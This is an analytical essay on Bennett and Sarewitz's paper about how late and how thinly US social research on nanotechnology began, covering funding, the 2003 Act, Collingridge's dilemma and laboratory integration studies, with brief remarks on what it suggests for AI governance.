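# Bennett and Sarewitz on the late start of social research on nanotechnology, and what it suggests for AI governance

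## The paper and the research programme it examined

In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Ira Bennett and Daniel Sarewitz (2005) examined how the United States government came to fund research on the social effects of nanotechnology, and how involved the scholars who study such effects were in the meantime. Nanotechnology is the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The scholars work mostly in science studies, the academic study of how science, technology and society shape one another. Bennett and Sarewitz found that these scholars took almost no part in public argument about nanotechnology until federal grants for studying it appeared, around 2001.

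Bennett and Sarewitz draw no lesson for artificial intelligence. AI comes up mainly because a 2003 US law mentioned that nanotechnology might help people build machines that exceed human intelligence. Any link to AI governance research (research on the rules, institutions and practices by which AI is or could be steered) is therefore an inference from the nanotechnology case. The case is still useful because both fields face the problem of how early social research has to start, and what else has to be in place, before it can change a technology.

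### Nanotechnology and the national initiative

At the nanoscale, surface and quantum effects start to dominate, and a material can gain physical, chemical or biological properties that it lacks in bulk. The National Science and Technology Council made this scientific case in *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), the document with which the White House presented its new programme to Congress. By 2003, nanoscale science and engineering had already contributed to catalysts and coatings, and to products as ordinary as paints and tyres, according to the NSET Subcommittee, through which federal agencies coordinate their nanotechnology work.

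The word also had a wilder meaning. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more of themselves. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that such self-copying machines could get out of control, and proposed that scientists give up some lines of research. Bennett and Sarewitz report that Mihail Roco, the official who led the federal programme, had a reputation for strong hostility to Drexler's ideas. The same word therefore covered both the programme's broad work on materials, electronics and medicine and the machines Drexler imagined. Bennett and Sarewitz remark that people were still arguing about the definition at the time of writing.

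President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a research programme across six federal agencies, at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research across the sciences, had already opened its first programme devoted to the nanoscale in 1991 with about $6 million, and an interagency working group had been preparing for the initiative since 1998.

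Bennett and Sarewitz put the initiative's funding at $270 million at the start and $961 million by 2004. The later figure is consistent with the historian W. Patrick McCray's account, in which federal agencies handed out almost a billion dollars that year. The earlier figure needs a small correction, because agencies were already spending $270 million on nanotechnology in fiscal year 2000, before the initiative began. For 2001, its first year, the administration asked Congress for $495 million. Spending in 2004 was about three and a half times what it had been in the year before the launch.

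The administration divided its $495 million request into five lines:

| Line of the 2001 request | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fundamental research | $170 million |
| "Grand challenges", such as storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube | $140 million |
| Research infrastructure | $80 million |
| Centres and networks | $77 million |
| Ethical, legal and social implications, together with workforce education and training | $28 million |

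The last line, for $28 million, covers both training engineers and studying the ethics of their work. The headline table does not separate the two, so readers cannot tell from it how much officials meant to spend on social research.

### Why social research came with the programme

Such research has usually been called "ethical, legal and social implications", or ELSI, since the Human Genome Project, the effort to read the whole of human DNA, set up a programme under that name about a decade before the NNI. Research on societal implications also covers economic effects, such as whose jobs disappear or who can afford the new medicine. Toxicology is separate. Laboratory scientists study whether a particle damages the lungs, and a government can fund a great deal of that work without learning anything about who gains from the particle. Officials tended not to distinguish between the two. In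 the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), E. Clayton Teague, the director of the NNI's coordination office, wrote that the initiative had "focused on the societal dimensions of nanotechnology since its inception", and gave environmental, health and safety work as the first example.

Teague's statement is accurate about what was promised. The officials who asked Congress for the money in February 2000 promised in the same document to study nanotechnology's legal, ethical, social and economic effects. They wrote that the research would "help us identify potential problems and teach us how to intervene efficiently". Bennett and Sarewitz describe this as a top-down commitment and trace it to precedent. Officials already had the examples of the genome programme and a federal initiative on the human dimensions of climate change. A presidential committee co-chaired by Joy had also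 advised the government to study the socioeconomic impacts of information technology.

Joy's alarming article appeared after the promise was already in print, so the promise was not a response to it. A likelier reason, beyond precedent, is the scale of the officials' own claims. They were telling Congress that nanotechnology would probably change how almost everything is designed and made, and it is hard to claim that without addressing the consequences. Worry about public hostility also became a motive, at least later. Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology's Promise and Its Potential Problems* (2004) described policymakers and scientists as promoting societal research partly to "head off a publicity fiasco".

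In 2000 the government did not have a body of researchers ready to do the work. A few years later, Cyrus Mody judged in *The larger world of nano* that the ELSI field in nanotechnology "barely existed before 2003".

### Two purposes in one book

On 28 and 29 September 2000 NSF held a workshop on the societal implications of nanotechnology, and Roco and the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge edited a book based on it. Bennett and Sarewitz pick out two reasons the book gives for doing social research. The first, on page 2, is to "boost the NNI's success" and let the country take advantage of the technology "sooner, better, and with greater confidence". The second, on page 17, is to help policymakers and the public understand how the technology is advancing and spreading, and "how to make necessary course corrections".

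Helping to speed a technology up and helping to correct its course are different jobs. A researcher whose task is to speed it up can report that the public is nervous or that engineers are scarce, and the programme can respond to either without changing anything it builds. A course correction might mean dropping a line of work or choosing another material, so someone with authority over the research has to hear the finding while the choice is still open. The two purposes will often agree, since a problem caught early can save a product, but they conflict when the finding is that an application should wait or should not go ahead at all.

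Bennett and Sarewitz thought the workshop "wide-ranging and ill-focused" and its participants mostly concerned with how to advance nanotechnology and its benefits. They credit a few contributors with raising harder questions about how technology transforms societies. (Sarewitz was one of the few.)

Official language did shift afterwards. NSF hosted a second workshop in December 2003, and Roco and Bainbridge, in the NSET Subcommittee's report on it, called the early involvement of social scientists and ethicists necessary and "a relatively new phenomenon". They wrote that these people were no longer to be mere commentators and that their advice would guide the scientists. This is close to the page 17 view, but the report's recommendations are more modest. Its summary lists nine as representative, and only one, on training graduate and postdoctoral students, mentions integrating social with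 technical research.

### The authors and their stake in the question

Bennett and Sarewitz both worked on science policy at Arizona State University's Consortium for Science, Policy, and Outcomes. Bennett was an assistant research professor there. Sarewitz directed the consortium and studied how decisions about science affect society, according to a Wilson Center biography.

Sarewitz had been part of the events that the paper describes. Bennett and Sarewitz disclose, in a parenthesis, that "the junior author" attended the 2000 workshop. They also cite the paper Sarewitz gave there, and that paper shows how much of the later argument was already in place. Michael Crow and Sarewitz, in *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation*, complained that federal research policy dealt with the conduct of science and with its products and gave no serious thought to what happened to society as a result.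 Programmes like the genome project's ELSI research had been "adjuncts to much, much larger core research agendas". They wanted social research whose findings would flow back into the innovation process, and they listed what it would take:

- case histories of how societies had responded to earlier technologies
- a running database of nanotechnology research, kept up as the field developed
- a programme of communication among scientists, policymakers, the media and the public
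- technology assessment carried out jointly by researchers, policymakers and members of the public

Crow and Sarewitz also took on the objection that nobody can prepare for a technology whose future nobody can predict. They answered that preparation depends on a base of knowledge, close attention to the present, and institutions able to learn and adapt, rather than on accurate prediction. This is a good answer, and any case for starting social research early needs something like it, but it leaves open how much a researcher can usefully say about a technology that hardly exists yet.

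Guston and Sarewitz (2002) then set out the approach at length under the name "real-time technology assessment". By 2005, Sarewitz had been recommending the remedy favoured in the paper for more than four years. That does not make the paper's evidence wrong. Others can check its publication counts and budget figures, and its list of scholarly books that failed to mention nanotechnology includes Sarewitz's own *Frontiers of Illusion* (1996). But his earlier advocacy is a reason for more caution where Bennett and Sarewitz move from explaining what went wrong to proposing a remedy.

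Money was also at stake, because NSF was running a competition for a national centre on nanotechnology in society when Bennett and Sarewitz wrote. They wondered in print whether it would produce anything new, and they mentioned the University of South Carolina's hopes of winning but not Arizona State's. A year later, Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology* (2006) reported that Arizona State would receive $6.2 million to set up one of two such centres. The *Annual Report for Award #0531194* (2010) from that centre, the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University (CNS-ASU), lists Bennett among the participants the centre was supporting.

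### What the paper claims

An openly available draft of the paper is dated January 2005, and *Science as Culture* published the article in 2006 (volume 15, issue 4, pages 309 to 325). The quotations and figures here come from the draft. In it, Bennett and Sarewitz mistakenly say that Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in 2004. Phelps and Fisher say it became law on 3 December 2003, the day the second workshop opened. The draft also predates the outcome of the NSF competition, so its remarks on the new centre are guesses. By the time the journal version came out, Bennett and Sarewitz's own university had won.

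Bennett and Sarewitz make three criticisms. First, scholars of science and society came late to nanotechnology and left the early discussion of its consequences to technologists, activists and science fiction writers. Second, the government then spent very little on social research, well under one per cent of its nanotechnology budget by their estimate. Third, NSF gave out grants through ordinary peer review to scattered universities, which suited the scholars' independence, but nobody had arranged for the findings to reach people who could act on them.

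The missing route is the most serious of these, because starting earlier would not have supplied it. If science studies scholars had turned to nanotechnology in 1990, with generous grants, they could still have spent the decade writing for one another. Bennett and Sarewitz saw a precedent in the genome project's ELSI programme, which they thought had gone wrong in much this way despite its much larger share of the budget.

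Bennett and Sarewitz were hopeful because the 2003 Act called for integration, which means doing social research together with technical research so that it can affect technical choices as scientists make them. They took this reading of the law from Fisher and Mahajan, who also saw in it "dueling technology policies", one for rapid development and the other for attention to society's concerns. The Act wrote into law much the same division as the one between page 2 and page 17 of the workshop book. Bennett and Sarewitz knew that most of the Act was about speeding up development, and they wrote, "We do not mean to be overly optimistic."

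Bennett and Sarewitz thought the scholars' absence had helped to give nanotechnology a 15-year head start on serious thinking about how to govern it. They also considered whether the absence had been a blessing, since it left congressional staff free to write a bolder law than academics might have asked for. They called that idea "perversely satisfying" but judged the first explanation closer to the truth.

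Bennett and Sarewitz leave open whether that start was too long, and they mean the question mark in their title. They end by asking whether scholars are willing "to get their hands dirty", and whether the momentum of nanotechnology is "still amenable to anticipatory governance", meaning roughly society's capacity to manage an emerging technology while it can still be managed. They say both answers may need to be yes if governments are to do better than the brittle, after-the-fact regulation that nuclear power and genetically modified food received. They do not say yes to either question, but they begin the paper by calling nanotechnology an infant, "arguably, still prenatal", which suggests they did not think it was too late.

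## How late and how small the social research was

Social research can be late compared with laboratory work, public debate, or the last point at which people could still change the technology without too much expense or disruption. Bennett and Sarewitz do not separate these meanings. They have strong evidence that social research lagged behind laboratory work, mixed evidence that it lagged behind public debate, and very little evidence about whether it came too late for people to change the technology.

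That last meaning matters most in practice, because research that starts ten years after the laboratory work can still be in time if the important choices have not yet been made. In *Moving engagement upstream*, Rogers-Hayden (2007) warns that public engagement may serve only "token purposes" if it comes too late to influence significant decisions.

### Three histories

Bennett and Sarewitz give separate histories of the science, the public speculation and the scholars. Their history of the science starts with a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman predicted that people would one day arrange atoms as they liked. In 1990, researchers at IBM spelled out the company's logo in xenon atoms. The Science Citation Index, a database of journal articles, listed 378 papers with the prefix "nano" in the title in 1990, 1,677 in 1991 and 23,015 in 2003. The number grew by about 24 per cent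 a year from 1991 to 2003.

Public speculation about nanotechnology began in earnest with Drexler's 1986 book, though few people noticed at first. The New York Times gave the book a short, sceptical review. The roboticist Hans Moravec made fun of it in Technology Review, but thought that building things atom by atom was inevitable. Novelists were keener, and published at least 37 science fiction novels featuring nanotechnology between 1985 and 2000. Press coverage grew later, with mentions of the word in a large news database rising from 183 in 1999 to 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003.

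Bennett and Sarewitz attribute this rise to the launch of the NNI, universities' promotion of their own research, and Bill Joy's article in *Wired*. Drexler had devoted a chapter to the dangers of self-copying machines and thought people could manage them, but Joy disagreed and so called for the "relinquishment" of some research.

Scientists who supported the NNI replied that self-copying nanobots were impossible, or that nobody could stop the research anyway. By Joy's logic, there would be a strong case for stopping the research if the machines were possible. Bennett and Sarewitz speculate that the first reply was heated because the scientists therefore needed the machines to be impossible. Even if this was the motive, it has no bearing on whether the machines could work.

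Searches of the social science and humanities indexes found "little if any academic interest" in nanotechnology during the 1990s. Two academic papers came out in 2001, both about nanotechnology in science fiction.

| What Bennett and Sarewitz looked for | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers with "nano" in the title | 378 (1990) | 23,015 (2003) |
| NSF grants with "nano" in the title | low tens a year (around 1990) | almost 600 (2003) |
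| Press mentions of "nanotechnology" | 183 (1999) | over 1,750 (2003) |
| Hardcover books with "nanotechnology" in the title | 21 (before 2000) | 84 (2000 to 2004) |
| Social science and humanities papers | "little if any" (1990s) | no count |

It's a pity that the last row, the one the argument depends on, has no numbers in it.

The phrase "15 year head start" also has no dates attached. Bennett and Sarewitz say federal funding for social research appeared around 2001, and fifteen years before that is 1986, when Drexler's book was published. The lag is ten years if counted from the jump in scientific papers in 1991. It almost disappears if counted from the press boom of 2000, since NSF held its first workshop on societal implications only five months after Joy's article. The scholars were therefore clearly behind the scientists and novelists, but only slightly behind the public debate.

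### How far to trust the counts

The title counts overstate how fast the research grew. Bennett and Sarewitz acknowledge that scientists were almost certainly relabelling existing work to suit "the latest funding fad". The prefix "nano" also appears in unrelated words such as "nanosecond". The fourfold jump between 1990 and 1991 seems more likely to reflect a change in what scientists called their work, or in what the index recorded, than the growing interest of federal funders, which Bennett and Sarewitz consider the main cause. NSF's first nanoscale programme, which was small, dates only from 1991, and papers take time to write and publish.

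A keyword search could also miss some of the social research. If chemists were doing nanotechnology in 1988 without using the word, sociologists could have been studying them without using it either. Bennett and Sarewitz also mention that *Scientometrics* and *Research Policy*, two science policy journals, published work tracking technical trends in nanotechnology during the 1990s. So their statement that nanotechnology was "nowhere on the agenda" of scholars in these fields is a little too strong.

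Other researchers found much the same gap. Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer of the University of Toronto wrote in *Mind the Gap* (2003) that there was a "paucity of serious, published research" on nanotechnology's ethical, legal and social implications. In *The emergence of social science research on nanotechnology* (2010), Philip Shapira, Jan Youtie and Alan Porter gathered 308 records of social science work on nanotechnology and examined its citations. Early authors cited scientists and visionaries more than they cited other social scientists. That is consistent with a field that had almost no past, but any new field could show the same pattern, even one that started promptly, because the first people to write about a technology have few colleagues to cite. The records support the claim that a literature was missing, but they don't establish that anyone was negligent.

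### What the spending figures show

Bennett and Sarewitz estimate that NSF committed about $10 million to social research in the programme's first four years, in grants ranging from about $30,000 to $1.7 million. They compare this with about $2.7 billion for the whole initiative, and the annual budget figures are consistent with that total. The National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) gives $464 million for 2001, an estimated $605 million for 2002 and a request for $710 million for 2003. Adding the $961 million for 2004 makes about $2.74 billion.

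The share depends a good deal on what one divides by:

| Compared with | Four-year total | Share taken by $10 million | Five per cent would have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal nanotechnology spending | $2.7 billion | 0.37% | $135 million |
| NSF's nanotechnology spending | $750 million | 1.3% | $37.5 million |

The last column applies the rule that Bennett and Sarewitz cite for the Human Genome Project, where they say the law set ELSI funding at five per cent of the total. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2014) describes a narrower law, a minimum that Congress set in 1993 for only the part of the project run by the National Institutes of Health. A rule for one agency's budget is closer to the table's second row, so the fairer comparison is $37.5 million, and NSF spent roughly a quarter of that.

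The genome law also contained an exemption. Under *42 U.S.C. § 285s. Purpose of Institute*, the institute's director can set the minimum aside for a year by certifying to Congress that too few proposals on the ethics of the genome project met the required standards. A similar rule for nanotechnology might have needed the exemption immediately. In fiscal year 2001, NSF invited proposals on societal implications as part of its nanotechnology competitions. According to the National Research Council, NSF received very few from individual social scientists or small groups and funded no social science projects.

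The National Research Council blamed the design of the competitions for much of this. NSF had given no nanotechnology money directly to its own social science directorate, so sociologists had to compete with the physicists and engineers for whom the call was mainly written. Applicants for the large centres had to include education, workforce training or public information, while studies of societal implications were one of six optional activities. No social scientists sat on the committees that reviewed the centres.

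This complicates the view that scholars began this work when funding became available. Few responded to the first invitation, as Bennett and Sarewitz would expect, but those who did had little chance of success.

The official budget shows $17 million for "societal implications" in 2001, or 3.7 per cent of the initiative, compared with five per cent for the genome project. But that line included education and workforce training as well as social research, and the National Research Council could not reconcile the figures behind it. Various documents put the year's commitment at anything from $16 million to $28 million. NSF reported spending about $8 million. The National Institutes of Health reported no activity, although the budget table gives it $2 million.

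Social research's share of the budget shows roughly how officials ranked it against the rest of the programme, but not whether the money was enough or whether anyone used the results. Historians and ethicists don't need clean rooms, so $10 million pays for far more of their work than it would of a laboratory's. The total is also somewhat inflated. Some officials told the National Research Council that 25 to 30 per cent of the increase for 2002 came from reclassifying or reallocating existing spending. The absence of any social science awards in 2001 is better evidence of neglect than either 0.37 or 1.3 per cent, because it doesn't depend on the choice of total.

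### Whether an earlier start would have helped

People outside the universities, including Drexler and Pat Roy Mooney, had been thinking about the consequences for years. Mooney led an activist organisation later known as the ETC Group, and in 1999 he published a long article that included ten pages on nanotechnology. Bennett and Sarewitz say the group was concerned with who would gain from the technology and how it might affect health and the environment. A social scientist might have asked the same questions, so it is fairer to say that nanotechnology had a head start on academic thinking than on all "serious thinking".

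Academics might have added a more detached view. Joy wanted some research stopped, and the NNI's promoters wanted it to go faster. Bennett and Sarewitz saw plenty of room between those positions for people who weren't promoting a technology or running a campaign.

But it isn't obvious what a scholar starting in 1990 would have studied, and they could have spent ten years on the wrong subject. The most vivid material available was Drexler's molecular machines. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, in The New Atlantis, reported in 2007 that only theoretical groundwork had been done on this kind of nanotechnology and that it had received no federal research money.

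The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought this was already happening. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a habit of starting with a remote possibility and ending with an urgent duty. Someone says that if science could extend human life indefinitely, withholding the treatment might amount to murder, which is reasonable to say about an imaginary case. The conditional then becomes a claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. Nordmann objects that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that people who devote it to incredible futures have less left for what laboratories are doing now.

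Two years later Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, looked at what had followed the Toronto warning. They found a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Quantity was no longer the problem, but they argued that too much of the work dealt with things like thought-reading devices and too little with near-term developments. Their near-term examples were deep-brain stimulation, which helps patients with Parkinson's disease but can also alter moods and even personalities, and remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

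Defenders of speculation usually argue that raising an irrelevant worry does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answer that this ignores what else the same people could have been studying. Grunwald, another philosopher in the dispute, accepts speculation if those who offer it make clear what kind of knowledge it is and do not present it as applied ethics.

A weakness of Nordmann's critique is that somebody has to decide which futures are incredible. Nordmann criticizes, for example, Nick Bostrom's argument that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years because nobody could be confident that there would be none. Nordmann was right that failing to rule something out is a poor reason to prepare for it, but anyone who had dropped the subject in 2007 on those grounds would have made a bad mistake.

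Nordmann also describes early research that needs no forecast. Researchers can study what already exists while a technology is emerging, such as the promises scientists make to get funding, how governments divide the money, and the visions that funding calls promote. A scholar could have studied all of these for nanotechnology in 1995. So the critique is a much stronger objection to some subjects of early research than to starting early.

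### Whether the choices were still open

The difficulty behind this dispute is called the dilemma of control, or Collingridge's dilemma. David Collingridge, who studied technology and decision-making, described it in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once they can see the harms, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time everybody could see these problems, too many other things depended on the car as it was.

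Collingridge had little faith in better prediction and recommended decisions that let people discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which includes his advice to keep several technical options open. They also note that a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than one that relies on a few very large ones.

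Croy objects that this advice needs the very foresight that Collingridge rules out. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can tell how much is worth spending on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees. People in 1990 could predict the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could have predicted those of the petrol car.

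If Croy is right, there is no single date after which social research on nanotechnology would have been too late. By 2003 some nanotechnology was already in tyres and paints, while Drexler's machines existed only on paper. Sarewitz and Woodhouse wrote that year that most of the research was still at a "precommercial stage". *Getting Nanotechnology Right the First Time*, in Issues in Science and Technology, said much the same about the safety of nanomaterials and judged that it was "not too late" to start managing them wisely. These are the opinions of people who wanted action, including Sarewitz himself. Testing them would mean listing the main decisions about nanotechnology and working out when each became hard to reverse, which can't be done by counting papers and press mentions.

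Officials organised much of the initiative's research around eleven "grand challenges", which they chose before NSF had funded any social science on nanotechnology, so that research came too late to affect the original list. But two years into the programme, its priorities could still change when people with authority over it wanted them to. The National Research Council records that officials added a twelfth challenge for 2003, on detecting and protecting against chemical, biological, radiological and explosive threats.

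## Whether social research could reach decisions in the laboratory

Officials could add a twelfth grand challenge because they already ran the programme, but a sociologist with a finding about nanotechnology had no such position. Bennett and Sarewitz therefore ask who was supposed to use the findings of social research and what those people could do with them. Starting the research earlier would not have answered either question.

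### Two earlier models

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology from 1974 until Congress abolished it in 1995. Its studies were meant to show elected members the likely consequences of their options. Bennett and Sarewitz accept that congressional politics diluted the office's influence, but they think its model was at least easy to understand, because the office wrote for people who had decisions to make.

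Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, point out that offices serving a parliament usually need a political trigger to start a study, and that they work at a distance from the laboratories. Under this model, scientists propose something and society then works out how to live with it. An office with a single client also depends on that client's goodwill, as the events of 1995 showed.

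In the ELSI programme of the Human Genome Project, academic social scientists and humanists worked separately from the genome scientists and didn't direct their results at anyone with a decision to make. From the outset, the programme studied the implications of whatever the scientists discovered rather than which science they should do. Several influential members of Congress worried early on that grants to academics would not produce anything useful for policy. The National Institutes of Health tried to set up a separate policy analysis group to connect the research to policy, but failed.

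Bennett and Sarewitz note that neither side wanted to change this. The geneticists kept control of their research agenda, and the bioethicists kept their grants and their freedom to choose their own questions. This diagnosis is depressing because it means the programme's uselessness to policymakers suited everyone in it.

### What the 2003 Act required

The 2003 Act lists eleven activities for the national nanotechnology programme. Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent?*, count seven on science, training and facilities, three on economic competition and one on society. The last of these requires the programme to ensure that people consider ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns "during the development of nanotechnology". It singles out the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity".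 It then gives four ways of doing this:

- a research programme on societal concerns, with wide circulation of the results
- activities on these concerns at interdisciplinary nanotechnology research centres
- integration of social research with technical research, "insofar as possible"
- regular public discussions, through means such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences

Fisher and Mahajan think the first of these would change little by itself, since laboratories don't usually seek outside advice on their work. The second would allow an ethicist to work down the corridor from engineers and never talk with them. Only the third would let social research affect what the engineers do, and Fisher and Mahajan knew of no earlier federal programme that had tried it.

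However, Fisher and Mahajan observe that the wording doesn't settle who should do the considering, or with what authority. A reluctant laboratory director could also easily cite "insofar as possible" to avoid complying.

Bennett and Sarewitz admit that the Act had much the same defect as the genome programme, since it provided no way for policymakers' questions to reach the researchers or for the results to reach policymakers. Integration avoids this problem by making bench scientists the users of the social research. The research then no longer needs policymakers to use it, but bench scientists can change only what their laboratory controls.

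The Act's push for speed comes from the three economic activities, one of which is "accelerating the deployment and application" of nanotechnology in the private sector. Congress did not say whether speed or reflection should give way when they conflicted, and Fisher and Mahajan could not tell whether attention to society was a goal in itself or a means of winning the race. The House Science Committee voted down an amendment to reserve at least five per cent of the money for research on societal and ethical implications, which is some evidence for the second reading. On the other side, John Marburger, the director of the White House science office, called the societal provisions "heavy machinery" and thought they showed an extraordinary level of congressional interest.

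### Where the clauses came from

Bennett and Sarewitz spoke to the congressional staff who drafted the bill. The staff knew that the genome programme had kept social research apart from the science, and they wanted to avoid that mistake. "It's common sense," one of them said. The same staffer said that Congress was "divorced from academic politics", so the drafters could simply make integration a condition of federal money.

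Scholars may have had more to do with this than the story suggests. In April 2003 Langdon Winner, a well-known science studies scholar, testified at a House Science Committee hearing on nanotechnology's societal implications. With the genome programme in mind, he warned the committee against a nanotechnology ethics programme cut off from research and policy. The committee had already asked every witness how to integrate societal concerns into research, so the idea did not start with his testimony. But scholars, including Sarewitz, had been criticising the genome programme for years, and the staff's common sense could have come partly from that criticism.

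Other clauses had more local origins. Senate staff wanted a national centre because the senior Democrat on their committee represented South Carolina, whose state university already had a large NSF grant for this kind of research and looked well placed to win it. A Democratic representative asked for the clause on public discussion in return for supporting the bill. Republican staff and the Bush administration opposed the clause, but the representative had leverage because science bills usually pass by unanimous consent, so a single member can in theory block one. The clause on artificial intelligence also reflected one representative's concerns.

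Fisher and Mahajan suggest that the AI clause might be either a sensible precaution against an unlikely but very serious outcome or an empty concession to fears that its drafters thought irrational. Bennett and Sarewitz valued it because it raised the question of whether a technology was desirable as well as whether it was safe. The clause had some effect on NSF's 2004 call for proposals for the new centre, which repeated it as one possible topic among many.

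These origins help explain why the Act was bolder than one might expect from a Congress in a hurry. They are also a reason to doubt how firmly anyone would enforce it, because a clause that one member obtains in a bargain may have few defenders once the bill has passed.

### Real-time technology assessment

Guston and Sarewitz had already described what integration might look like. Their four-part scheme closely follows Crow and Sarewitz's earlier list but adds an account of how the parts would work together. One of their examples is a zeolite, a crystal with pores that chemists can design at the nanoscale. People might release zeolites into dirty air to trap pollutants, but they might then worry about breathing in the crystals.

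Historical cases would suggest how the public might respond, and a map of current research would show which laboratories were working on the crystals. Surveys and studies of press coverage would pick up the worry about breathing them in while it could still affect the design. The assessment itself would then go roughly as follows:

1. Social researchers visit a laboratory, read its publications and write a scenario of where its work is heading.
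2. The scientists discuss the scenario with members of the public, and together they work out alternatives.
3. The scientists talk these over with colleagues and may choose a different research question or application.
4. Everyone records what they did, in interviews or diaries, and the social researchers see which scenario comes about.

Guston and Sarewitz say this yields the testable hypothesis that such discussions lead scientists to make choices with better effects. This is harder to test than they suggest, because if the chemists end up with a crystal that is safe to breathe, nobody can observe what they would have made without the discussions. A fair test would need a comparison with similar laboratories that held no such discussions.

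They did foresee practical problems. The field was already too large for one assessment, so they proposed pilot projects and hoped others would copy the successful ones. They thought broad acceptance might take decades. They also feared that the public would find the subject too abstract, since people usually mobilise only after a technology reaches the market.

### Twelve weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on integration comes from Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a project that NSF funded and Erik Fisher led. It was smaller in scope than real-time technology assessment and left out the public. A social scientist, usually a doctoral student, joined a laboratory for about 12 weeks and talked regularly with its researchers about decisions they were making. Fisher had developed the method during an earlier 33-month study.

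The conversations followed a set of questions that Fisher calls a decision protocol. The social scientist asked what the researcher was trying to do, what problems had come up, what else the researcher could do and whom the work might affect, instead of working from a list of ethical topics. After reporting their observations to the laboratory, the social scientist watched for changes. The researchers decided for themselves whether to change anything.

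*Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, a later study that used the same method, describes the change it looks for as a sequence. At first, assumptions about society influence the work without anyone noticing. The researcher then becomes aware of them and may deliberately change something.

Researchers often took some time to recognize that they were making decisions. One laboratory director told a student, "We don't really make decisions around here." At the end of an exercise, a researcher in the same study said, "I guess this really is a decision!" Fisher and Guston (2012) report in *STIR* that this shift was fairly typical.

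Fisher's final report covers 30 studies in 13 countries. The laboratories worked on synthetic biology, neuroscience and other fields as well as nanotechnology. In 93 per cent of the studies, researchers came to see their work differently. Fisher gives the other results as percentages too, and they correspond to these numbers of studies:

| What the study recorded | Protocol structured the conversations (22 studies) | It did not (8 studies) | All 30 studies |
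|---|---|---|---|
| More deliberation about values or society | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Practical changes to the research | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The difference between 20 out of 22 and none out of 8 is too large to be due to chance. But the social scientists chose whether to use the protocol, and those who used it may have been keener to produce changes or may have found more willing laboratories. They also recorded the results themselves. All the laboratories had agreed to host a study. Laboratories change their procedures all the time, and there was none without a visitor for comparison. The table is good evidence that structured conversations can accompany changes in a willing laboratory, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if a law imposed them on an unwilling one.

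Most of the changes that Fisher and Guston describe are modest. After one student gave a presentation on ethics and safety, several people started wearing their lab coats again. Another student talked to an environmental engineering group about how it disposed of nanomaterials. One researcher described the discussion as "a waste of time", but soon stopped putting the materials in the municipal rubbish. The researcher also called a meeting to decide whether they counted as hazardous waste, but the group couldn't settle the question. In a third laboratory, a student pointed out that the group was justifying its long-term research with two contradictory visions, and the director said it might soon be time to reconsider the agenda.

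The disposal case is the most interesting because it shows both a strength and a limit of this method. Twelve weeks of conversation uncovered a gap in the rules that nobody in the laboratory had noticed, but filling it was a regulator's job, and the project had no way to reach one.

A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that some changes had lasted and others hadn't, and that the lasting ones were connected with a student's own research motivations. This fits Fisher's finding that the conversations also made research more efficient, as when one laboratory cut nearly 15 hours from a treatment process. Fisher concludes that creativity and social responsiveness can reinforce each other, and they evidently can. But scientists who are free to ignore the advice have the least reason to follow it when a social concern counts against the research itself.

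### A network of researchers

NSF funded two national centres, CNS-ASU and one at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Responsible Development, Social Science, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)* (2024) puts their total cost at over $23 million. That is more than twice Bennett and Sarewitz's estimate of NSF's spending on all such research in the programme's first four years.

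Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *Research Network Emergence*, collected 1,760 publications on nanotechnology and society from 1990 to March 2013 to see what CNS-ASU had produced. They linked 292 to the centre, including seven that came out before it existed. The centre's output turned upward in 2010, about five years after it opened. Youtie and colleagues suggest that a new centre needs time to organise itself, collect data and write. If so, officials who fund social research only once they need it may wait another five years for much of it to appear.

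The centre's senior members made up only 3 per cent of the authors in the co-authorship network but were at its core, averaging 7.3 links each, compared with 2.0 for authors outside the centre. The centre's members and affiliates wrote papers with people in 22 countries. The network as a whole was loose, and most authors did not belong to any connected group.

Youtie and colleagues also report that the centre's papers received 14 per cent of all citations in the field, almost a third more than their share of publications would predict. That comparison doesn't fit their own publication count. If all 292 publications belong to the set of 1,760, the centre's share is nearly 17 per cent, and its papers received slightly fewer citations than average.

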